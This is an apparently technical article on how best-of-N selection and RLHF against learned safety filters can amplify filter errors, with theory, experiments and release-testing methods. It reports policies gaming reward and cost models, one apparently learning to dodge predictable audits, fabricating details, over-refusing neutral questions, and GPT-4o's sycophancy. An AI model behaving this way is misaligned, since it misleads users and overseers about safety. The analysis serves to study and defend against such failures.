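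Filtering and ranking responses after training changes no weights, but it is still optimisation against a learned constraint. The system picks the response that the reward model scores highest among those the filter accepts, and increasing N, the number of responses sampled, strengthens the optimisation. The effects are much easier to measure than those of training because the policy stays fixed. Researchers can label one pool of responses and use it to test any filter, reward model or N, whereas each change of setting in training needs a new run and new labels.

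### Contamination and amplification

Safety hacking occurs when the returned response passes the learned safety test but fails the true one. Wachi and colleagues divide it into two stages, contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of responses accepted by the filter that are harmful. Amplification occurs when the ranking picks harmful responses more often than a random choice among the accepted ones would.

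Suppose each sample has a 1% chance of being a harmful response that passes the filter and outscores every safe response the policy can give. The system returns a harmful response whenever any of the N samples is of this kind, so the probability of a harmful output is at least 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

The main theorem also covers cases where safe responses can score highly. Pick any reward level as a bar. Let a be the chance that one sample is safe, accepted and above the bar, and b the chance that it is harmful, accepted and above the bar. If no safe response clears the bar and at least one harmful response does, the system must return a harmful one. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

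(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

The example above has a = 0 and b = 0.01. If a is 0.001 instead, the bound is 57% at N = 100 and 60% at N = 500, but only 37% at N = 1,000, because at least one safe response is then likely to clear the bar too. Raising the bar can then give a better bound. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows if the bar can be raised with N so that the expected number of safe responses above it, Na, falls to zero while the expected number of harmful ones, Nb, grows without limit.

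In other words, the accepted harmful responses must have a heavier upper tail of learned reward than the accepted harmless ones. Only the relative heaviness matters, so neither tail needs to be heavy enough to defeat a KL budget. If the reward model's errors are Gaussian in both groups and true rewards are bounded, it is enough for the errors to have a larger standard deviation among the harmful responses, however rare those responses are.

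A very accurate filter therefore doesn't rule out safety hacking. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible responses, where the filter wrongly accepts the harmful one and the reward model scores it slightly higher than the other. If the model generates the harmful response 0.1% of the time, the filter is right 99.9% of the time, but drawing about 3,000 samples gives a 95% chance of returning that response. The result extends to averages over prompts. If the tail condition holds for 10% of prompts, the overall rate of safety hacking eventually reaches at least 10%.

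### A toy problem with a known answer

Wachi and colleagues first simulated a case where they set the true rewards and knew which responses were harmful. Each sample had a 39% chance of being safe and accepted, a 1% chance of being harmful and accepted, and a 60% chance of being rejected. The true reward was 0.8 for the safe responses and 0.2 for the accepted harmful ones. The reward model's scores had Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe responses and 1.0 for the harmful ones.

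At N = 1, 2.3% of the returned responses were harmful, close to the 1 in 40 among all responses that pass the filter. At N = 8,192, 99.96% were harmful, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.786 to 0.200. This happens because, among 8,192 samples, the filter accepts about 3,200 safe responses and only about 80 harmful ones, but the harmful ones' errors vary so much more that their top score is around 2.6, compared with around 1.5 for the safe ones.

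Two controls support this explanation. When both groups had the same error spread, safety hacking fell to zero by N = 32, because the safe responses were actually better. Choosing at random among accepted responses kept the rate of safety hacking near its starting level at every N. Drawing more samples was harmful only when the ranking favoured the filter's mistakes.

### The same candidates under two reward models

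The language-model experiment used 714 adversarial prompts from three public benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept those that Llama Guard 3 rated at least 95% likely to be safe. They then ranked the accepted responses with each of two reward models: Beaver, from the Safe RLHF project, and Skywork, a newer model. They used a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark as a proxy for whether a response was actually harmful.

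| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful selections at N = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Harmful selections at N = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Of these, no safe response was available | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Of these, a harmful response outscored every safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The percentages exclude cases where the system abstained, and the last two rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The candidates, the filter's decisions and the harm labels were identical in both columns, so the filter was equally accurate in both. Average filter accuracy therefore could not have been used to predict whether sampling more responses would make the system more or less safe. That depended on which accepted responses the reward model ranked highest.

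Dai and colleagues trained their reward model on helpfulness rankings alone. Skywork may have done better because its broader training signal also penalises harmful answers, though the experiment did not test this. If so, a reward model that ignores harm by design, as in constrained RLHF, is the riskier choice.

The measured effect is far smaller than in the toy problem. With ShieldGemma as the filter instead of Llama Guard, and Beaver as the ranker, harmful selections rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. At N = 256, when the filter had accepted both safe and harmful responses, the ranker chose a harmful one 35% of the time. These figures imply that about 40% of prompts had at least one accepted harmful response among the 256. A worse reward model could therefore have nearly tripled the harmful selections with the same filter.

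The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags some thorough but harmless answers, selecting by a helpfulness reward would favour those too, and some of the measured amplification would be false. As a separate check, Wachi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score the selected responses for safety and usefulness together. With Beaver, those scores also got worse as N grew, which gives some support for the amplification, but no humans labelled the selected responses.

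The fall with Skywork also does not guarantee that larger values of N are safe. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible patterns as optimisation gets stronger: true quality can keep improving, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. They state that any bounded measure of quality can change direction at most once, but this requires a further assumption, such as true quality itself changing direction at most once as the learned score rises. Without such an assumption, a system that looks safe at N = 16 and N = 256 could still get worse at N = 1,000.

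### What limiting concentration can and cannot do

Wachi and colleagues prove a second theorem that limits amplification whatever N is. Let κ be the share of harmful responses among those the filter accepts from the reference policy. For any method that returns only accepted responses,

|P(harmful) − κ| ≤ √(χ² · κ(1 − κ))

Here χ² is the method's chi-squared divergence from the distribution of accepted responses. The paper calls this coverage control because a method with a small χ² still covers most of the responses the reference policy would produce.

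Plain best-of-N has no such limit. Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that choosing the best of n responses gives a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n and a chi-squared divergence of at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table applies these formulas to n accepted responses when κ is 2.5%, as in the toy problem. The last column is the exact result if every harmful response outscores every safe one.

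| Accepted responses | KL, at most | Chi-squared, at most | Coverage bound on harm | Harm in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.3 | 20% | 10% |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 7.3 | 45% | 33% |
| 256 | 4.5 nats | 127 | no limit | 99.8% |

A KL divergence of 4.5 nats would fall within the KL limits of many training runs, yet almost every returned response could still be harmful. The KL column can also overstate the true divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

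To keep chi-squared small, Wachi and colleagues clip the rewards to a fixed range and then choose an accepted response at random, favouring higher rewards. Each accepted response gets the weight max(r − ℓ, 0)/β, with ℓ set so that the average weight is 1. Suppose four accepted responses have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 3. Constrained best-of-N always returns the last one. The weighted choice returns it 62.5% of the time when β = 1 (which gives ℓ = 0.5) and 34% of the time when β = 4, not far above the 25% of a uniform random choice.

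This method, constrained pessimistic sampling, keeps chi-squared below the reward range divided by β. In the toy problem, with a range of 4 and β = 1, the theorem allows up to 34% harmful selections. The measured rate did not exceed 2.4% at any N. With weaker regularisation (β = 0.02), the rate rose to 15% at N = 8,192.

The bound does not correct for harmful responses that pass the filter. If 9% of accepted responses are harmful, a method that stays exactly at the accepted distribution returns harmful responses 9% of the time. Lowering that share requires a better filter or a ranking that happens to favour safe responses, as Skywork's did. At N = 256 with Skywork, the regularised method returned harmful responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-N. The regularised method moved less far from the accepted distribution, so it missed much of the improvement from Skywork's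 ranking. The gap amounts to about 13 prompts, so its exact size is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with the theory.

The unconstrained version of this method shows the same pattern. Huang, Block and colleagues introduced it in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) and proved that its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, whereas best-of-N can get steadily worse once N is too large. They tested both with N = 8,192 on school mathematics problems, using Phi-3-Mini. With a weak reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary sampling, while the regularised method raised it by 0.9%. With a better reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the regularised method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

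*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore adjusts how cautiously it selects responses for each prompt. Its theory favours strong selection when high-scoring responses are very rare, and chi-squared regularisation when many responses score near the top of the range. The method uses the highest scores in the sample to estimate which case applies, then sets the regularisation between KL and chi-squared. It reached higher true rewards than the fully cautious method on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also criticises over-conservative selection, and its alternative kept improving as N increased on school mathematics.

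Neither adjustment solves the safety problem. Beaver and Skywork differed in whether their top-scoring responses were safe or harmful, and developers cannot tell this from the shape of the overall score distribution. They can find out only by labelling some of the top-ranked accepted responses and comparing their harm rate with that of a random sample of accepted responses.

### Setting the weight on cost without training

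After training, a cost model can help rank responses instead of serving as a hard filter. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which Chittepu and colleagues published in July 2026, ranks responses by reward minus λ times cost and sets λ so that the average learned cost meets a limit.

The calibration step uses the unchanged model to sample 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. For a trial value of λ, it weights each response by exp((r − λc)/β), as in the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, and computes the weighted average cost. That average can only fall as λ rises, so a binary search finds the value at which it equals the threshold. To allow for differences between the calibration prompts and real ones, Chittepu and colleagues repeat the search on 10,000 resampled sets of prompts and use the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values. The 10,000 searches take about two minutes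 in total.

The results below are for best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B.

| Threshold on average learned cost | Calibrated λ | Average learned cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | no solution | – |

The method met every threshold it could reach, so the calibration works as intended. Best-of-20 may not match the formula exactly, because it returns the single top response, whereas the formula describes a weighted choice. For decoders that score one token at a time, Chittepu and colleagues present λ only as a reasonable heuristic.

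In the table, tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.5 multiplies λ by ten, to 17.4. At that value, the ranking depends almost entirely on the cost model, so the system returns roughly the lowest-cost response of the 20. That response tends to be one whose harm the cost model underestimates. Khalaf and colleagues compare this kind of selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. A rising multiplier amplifies cost errors in training through the same effect.

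The constraint applies to the learned cost, so these results do not show that harm fell. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons, so a threshold of −4 does not correspond to a known rate of harm. They set the threshold at −4 for Llama and +0.8 for Qwen, based on each model's starting cost.

Separate reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored the responses to 1,024 test prompts. Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ gave the best balance of reward and cost among the methods that don't change the model's weights, although Safe RLHF was better overall. But when GPT-4o mini rated the same responses, best-of-20's harmlessness ratings barely changed between λ = 0, the calibrated 0.6 and an excessive 2.0.

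Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF models. They suggest it blends the two into a general impression of quality. That may be part of the reason, but the same judge gave three token-by-token methods better harmlessness ratings as λ rose, so it could detect such a change. Best-of-20 may also have lowered the learned cost without reducing harm much. Human ratings of responses selected at λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 would separate the two explanations.

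### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The coverage inequality still applies without change, because it is the chi-squared bound on a trained policy's average error, applied to a single event. If 1% of the reference policy's responses are harmful ones that the cost model accepts, a trained policy at a chi-squared divergence of 1 gives such responses at most 11% of the time. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the chi-squared divergence is large enough that this bound is at least 26%.

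Training can amplify a filter's mistakes much as ranking does. Khalaf and colleagues study best-of-N where N is one plus a Poisson-distributed random number. When learned rewards are uniformly distributed over a fixed range, this method comes within 0.007 nats of the best KL-penalised policy with the same average reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the formal link between best-of-N and KL-constrained reinforcement learning to processes with memory, in which each output depends on earlier ones. So if most of the highest-ranked responses that pass the filter are harmful, idealised training will favour them too.

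Real training differs from that ideal, so the measured percentages are only suggestive. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement. A constraint on average cost also allows some responses that a filter would reject, though RePO comes closer to a filter.

The largest difference is that training uses feedback, so it can move step by step towards exploits that the reference policy almost never produces, whereas independent samples all come from that policy. Wachi and colleagues expect procedures that repeatedly steer towards high scores to amplify filter errors more than independent sampling does, but they have not measured this. Skywork's improvement is therefore weak evidence that training against Skywork would be safe.

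LARA's λ has the same role as the multiplier in training, so it could provide a sensible starting value for a training run, though Chittepu and colleagues did not try this. The estimate's range is limited because reweighting 20 sampled responses can only represent a policy at most ln 20, or about 3 nats, from the reference, and it cannot include responses outside that sample.

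## Testing whether the constraint holds

Training logs and filter scores both come from learned models, so developers can't rely on either to establish whether a policy is safe enough to release. They need a separate test, with a pass mark set before they see the results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, from June 2025, offers such a test with a sound proof, but the proof is about the cost model's scores, not about whether the policy's outputs are actually safe.

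### A release test with a guarantee

The method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), splits the prompts into a training set and a set held back for the final test. It trains the policy with the usual reward, KL penalty and multiplier, but under a tighter limit:

mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

The trained policy then answers the m held-out prompts. The frozen cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

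U = c̄ + t · s / √m

Here c̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the m scores, and t comes from Student's t distribution. The value of t depends on δ, the highest probability of a wrong release that developers will accept. They release the policy if U is at most τ. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and they can use the base model instead.

The main runs used δ = 0.1 and 4,000 held-out prompts. If costs have a standard deviation of 6, the final test adds only 0.12 to the average. The training limit is far stricter. K includes allowances for noise in the training batch and in the final test, which are multiplied by 4 and 2 respectively because training in effect tries out many policies. For a batch of 128 responses, K is about 0.5, so the training target is an average about 3 units below τ, and a policy that reaches it will pass the final test easily.

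The researchers ran 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, each on 1,000 resampled data points. All 30 policies passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes would happen only 4% of the time, so this result supports the guarantee. But since no trial produced a policy that exceeded the limit, the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch one.

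A second experiment, with Llama3.2-3B, ran one trial at each of five thresholds (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. As the researchers acknowledge, one trial per threshold can't establish a failure rate. Safe RLHF is also trained to meet the threshold with no margin, so a little noise can leave its cost just above it. Training it with a threshold 3 units lower might have closed much of the gap with HC-RLHF.

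The same cost model scored both experiments. GPT-4o mini provided an outside check on 100 unseen prompts. With Llama3.2-3B, it rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. Two equally safe policies would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so this is mild evidence of a real improvement.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof defines an unsafe policy as one whose average learned cost exceeds τ. Such a policy passes only if the bound U falls below that average, which happens with probability at most δ because each held-out score is an independent, unbiased estimate of the average. The proof does not involve true harm, so the guarantee covers the error from testing on a sample of prompts but not errors in the cost model.

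In the earlier Gaussian example, the second kind of error is much larger. Suppose training stops at an average learned cost of −0.1. With 4,000 test prompts, U is about 0.03 above the sample average, so the policy will almost certainly pass a threshold of zero, even though its average true cost is 0.7. Using more test prompts would bring U closer to the sample average but wouldn't change the true cost.

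HC-RLHF's cost model also omits the safety labels that anchor zero, so a threshold of zero has no fixed meaning.

The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 prompts. Developers can avoid this assumption by using Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that costs be bounded. If costs span 40 units, the allowance is then 0.68 instead of 0.12. Both versions also assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which the researchers warn may not be true.

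δ bounds the probability that the procedure releases an unsafe policy, which differs from the probability that a released policy is unsafe. With δ = 0.1, if 100 training runs all produced policies just over the cost limit, about ten could pass, and all ten would be unsafe.

### Estimating the harmful rate with human labels

Testing true cost requires people to judge the trained policy's own responses. They can judge just a sample, because the cost model can first sort the responses into groups. Suppose it flags 1% of 10,000 responses as harmful. People label a random sample from each group and find that 80% of the flagged sample and 2% of the unflagged sample are harmful.

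| | Responses | Harmful in the labelled sample | Estimated harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Unflagged | 9,900 | 2% | 198 |
| All | 10,000 | – | 278 |

The estimated harmful rate is 2.8%, nearly three times the rate the cost model reports. The model looks accurate on the responses it flags, but it flags only 29% of the harmful responses.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. If people labelled 500 of those responses and found 10 harmful, the 95% interval for that group would run from about 1.0% to 3.6%. Even if they also labelled all 100 flagged responses, the overall rate of harmful responses could still be between 1.8% and 4.4%. Labelling 2,000 unflagged responses and finding 40 harmful would narrow this to between 2.2% and 3.5%. Reviewing only the flagged responses to save money would miss most of the harmful ones.

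Finding violations and measuring how many a scanner catches can be hard in practice. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers used an automatic scanner to look for violations and aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. They still struggled to find 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many the scanner caught had wide confidence intervals.

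Developers can also sample in proportion to risk. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system for online platforms that samples risky content more often, then weights each item to keep the estimate unbiased. An item with a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 items. This works well when the classifier's risk scores are roughly right. If training has exploited the cost model, harmful responses that the model scores as safe will be among the least likely to be sampled. Sampling just one that had a 1 in 100 chance of selection would raise the estimated rate of harm across 10,000 responses by one percentage point. Giving every response a reasonable minimum chance of selection keeps such swings small.

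### Corrections borrowed from another policy

A cheaper approach is to measure the cost model's error rates once and use them to correct its scores for every later policy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out this kind of correction for language models that grade responses. For harm, the formula is

harmful rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

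The catch rate is the share of harmful responses that the cost model flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. In the example above, these rates are 29% and 0.2%, and the formula returns 2.8%. If developers had instead measured them on the reference policy's responses, where the cost model caught 90% of the harmful responses with the same false alarm rate, the formula would have returned 0.9%. This corrected estimate would be slightly worse than the raw 1%, but someone reading the report would probably trust it more.

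*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found shifts like this without any training against the judge. The judge's quality is its catch rate minus its false alarm rate, so 0 means it is no better than guessing. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the figure was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. In one subject, using a shared correction to compare two models gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. The study used exam questions rather than safety judgements, but there is more reason to expect such a shift when a policy has been optimised against a cost model. The labelled outputs should therefore come from the policy under test.

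When fresh labels are available, a judge can help, but often less than one would hope. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction for the judge's errors into a pass-or-fail test. Developers estimate the judge's error rates on a small human-labelled set, run the judge on a much larger set, and accept the policy if the judge flags a low enough share. The cut-off is stricter with fewer human labels. On Safe RLHF data, this test accepted safe models more often than one based on the human labels alone, provided the judge was reliable.

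The judge must be very reliable when harm is rare. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when using the judge improves on the human labels alone. If the limit is 5%, the policy's true harmful rate is 3%, and the judge catches 90% of harm, the judge helps only if its false alarm rate is below about 1.7%. They also tested methods that start from the human labels and use the judge only to reduce the noise, and these usually did better. The two-group estimate above is closely related to those methods, and it remains valid even if the cost model is poor.

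Even with these tests, the human labels can be wrong. Safe RLHF's crowdworkers often disagreed about safety, so difficult responses need more than one careful reviewer.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose people label 300 independent responses and find no harm. If the true rate of harmful responses were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The result therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, if there are no failures in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Drug-safety researchers apply this "rule of three" to side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

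A rate just below 1% still allows nearly 10,000 harmful responses per million. For a serious category of harm, developers may want a limit of 1 in 10,000, and supporting that claim takes about 30,000 trials with no harmful responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that beyond some point it is unrealistic to keep enlarging the benchmark, and the claim has to rest on other kinds of evidence. The paper also defends benchmarks for common harms. When comparing harmful-response rates of 1% and 0.5%, a result of no harmful responses on 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. When comparing 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts them by a factor of only 1.3.

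Requiring zero failures also rejects many good policies. A policy with a true harmful-response rate of 0.5% would fail a 300-response test almost four times in five. A larger test helps mainly by allowing more safe policies to pass. With 2,000 labels, developers can allow 12 harmful responses and still support a claim of "below 1%", and the same policy would pass about 79% of the time.

The upper limit also assumes that the prompts are independent. Many test sets contain families of prompts written from one template, and a policy tends to pass or fail a whole family together. If 300 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they are equivalent to about 158 independent prompts by Kaur's approximation, and the upper limit nearly doubles to 1.9%.

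Sampling several responses to each prompt can also make failure counts hard to interpret. Anthropic's Claude 2 model card counted four bad cases among 328 prompts, but testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that the published count doesn't give the share of responses that were bad, which is what users experience. Repeated sampling does help identify dangerous prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts, and that three responses raised this to 95%. But a majority verdict can hide a prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in five. For a fixed number of labels, using more prompts with one response each gives a better estimate of the overall rate.

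Prompts in public benchmarks also differ from what users ask. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks. Developers should at least report results for ordinary and hostile prompts separately, and weight those results by the mix of prompts they expect after release.

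Expert attackers can find failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss, but 100 variations on one idea by the same expert count as only one trial. How strongly a failed attack suggests that a model is safe depends on how often the same attacker breaks unsafe models compared with acceptable ones. If the attacker breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time, one failed attack shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the factor is 1.5. Developers using constrained RLHF can measure the success rate against unsafe models by training a policy on the reward alone and asking the attackers to break it.

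### Warning signs during training

Growing disagreement among cost models is one cheap sign that it is time to buy more labels. Three others are worth plotting alongside it.

| Sign | What it suggests | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cost falls while an independent evaluator's harm score rises | Over-optimisation against the cost model | The evaluator misreads the new policy's style |
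| Disagreement among cost models grows | Responses have moved away from the labelled ones | Harder prompts in recent batches |
| Responses converge on one form | The policy has found a feature that scores well | Consistent, appropriate refusals |
| Refusals rise | Too much caution, or refusal phrases in front of harmful content | The policy is learning to refuse dangerous requests |

The most direct sign of over-optimisation is a divergence between the learned cost and the evaluator's score, but it may be less dramatic than the classic curves suggest. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small policies against learned reward models and used two larger reward models as the gold evaluator. The learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward levelled off without falling much. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward was not reflected in the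 gold reward. The learned cost can also stay flat at its limit, so a rising harm score is a warning even when the learned cost has not changed.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, average scores hid large changes in behaviour. They used two reward models with the same accuracy on held-out data, 79.8%, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Policies trained against the Qwen-based model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and people's works in at least 97% of tests. Policies trained against the Llama-based model left 67% or 98% of neutral factual questions unanswered, depending on the starting model, up from 10% and 21%. Small fixed sets of probe questions exposed both behaviours. An equivalent test for a safety constraint would use a set of harmless questions that sound alarming and a set of dangerous questions in mild language, and repeat the same questions at every checkpoint.

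Steady agreement among cost models is weak reassurance, because even varied models can share errors, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also notes.

Responses can quickly converge on one form when the scoring model has a simple bias. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. A policy could exploit a cost model in the same way if the cost model mistakes apologies for safety (the refusal-cue shortcut). Convergence is more worrying on ordinary prompts, where answers ought to vary, than on hostile ones. A rise in refusals needs a similar check, with people reading whole responses and not only the opening sentences.

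*EvalStop* (2026) automates the check for the first sign by stopping a run when an outside evaluation diverges from the reward score. In tests on simulated training curves, it stopped about one in 70 healthy runs early, but its error rate on real runs is unknown.

### How a reused test becomes a target

An evaluator stays independent only while its results don't influence the policy, even indirectly through the choice of checkpoint. If developers test 20 checkpoints on 300 responses each, every checkpoint has a true harmful rate of 3%, and the results vary independently, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one checkpoint will show four or fewer harmful responses, a rate of 1.3% or less. Choosing that checkpoint and reporting its score would understate its harmful rate by more than half. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem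 for prompt and program search, where the winner's score on reused test items may not match its performance on new ones.

Fresh prompts remove this element of luck but not the judge's errors, which are the more serious problem for safety. Choosing the checkpoint with the best score from a particular judge favours policies whose harm that judge misses, much as best-of-N favours responses whose harm the cost model misses. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) treats benchmark failures and reward over-optimisation as related problems because either selection or training can expose a mismatch between a score and what it is meant to measure.

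*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) discloses two problems with its evaluation. Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the training reward and also judged the final test, using the same criterion. The researchers had also evaluated earlier, shorter runs on the same 200 test prompts and increased the training budget after seeing no effect, so results on those prompts influenced the training even though the policy had not seen them.

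The HC-RLHF guarantee weakens if developers keep testing policies until one passes. If a policy just over the limit has up to a 10% chance of passing each test (δ = 0.1), ten independent attempts with such policies give up to a 65% chance that at least one passes. Dividing δ by the planned number of attempts restores the original 10% limit, provided each attempt uses fresh prompts. If developers reuse the prompts, each result can also influence the next policy. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) handles this by revealing only whether each version passed and by dividing the allowed error among all the sequences of decisions that could occur. The paper also notes that reusing real benchmarks has often caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. This suggests that lucky passes on reused prompts may be less of a problem than the theory implies, but it doesn't address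 harms that the judge consistently misses.

Using an evaluator in training can improve a policy, but the evaluator is then no longer independent. Wang and colleagues tried random audits, which replaced the learned reward with the gold one for some responses and penalised inflated scores. Because the gold evaluator had influenced training, they used separate judges for the final comparison. They also tried audits triggered when two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed threshold. The policy then produced about 3.7% more responses than expected just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The difference could be chance, but a policy learning to avoid a predictable check would be expected to behave this way. Developers who want to keep using the warning signs above should likewise leave them out of the training objective.

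A sensible arrangement is to use one set of prompts and judges for tuning and reserve a second set for a single release decision. People label the responses to the second set of prompts without knowing which policy produced them. If the policy fails, developers can learn from those labels and retrain, but they then need a new set for the next decision.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The company finished the rollout on 25 April, began reversing it on 28 April and published the longer of the two accounts on 2 May.

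The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes user ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the new signal.

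OpenAI describes a weighted set of reward signals with no cost model or threshold, so this was not a failure of a learned cost constraint. It still shows how a restraint can weaken without anyone removing it, because adding a reward in one direction reduces the relative influence of every signal that pushes the other way. An adaptive multiplier would have increased the weight on the restraint, but only if a cost model had been measuring sycophancy.

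OpenAI's testing failed in ways that are relevant to testing any constraint. Offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users generally looked good. But the trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. They were therefore not an independent check, because a policy that had learned to win approval would probably do well on them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update on the basis of the favourable results.

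OpenAI later said that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block launches over behavioural concerns even when the metrics looked good. Developers of a constrained policy could agree in advance that if a reviewer raises such a concern in writing, they will collect new human labels on the behaviour the reviewer noticed before anyone can approve the release.
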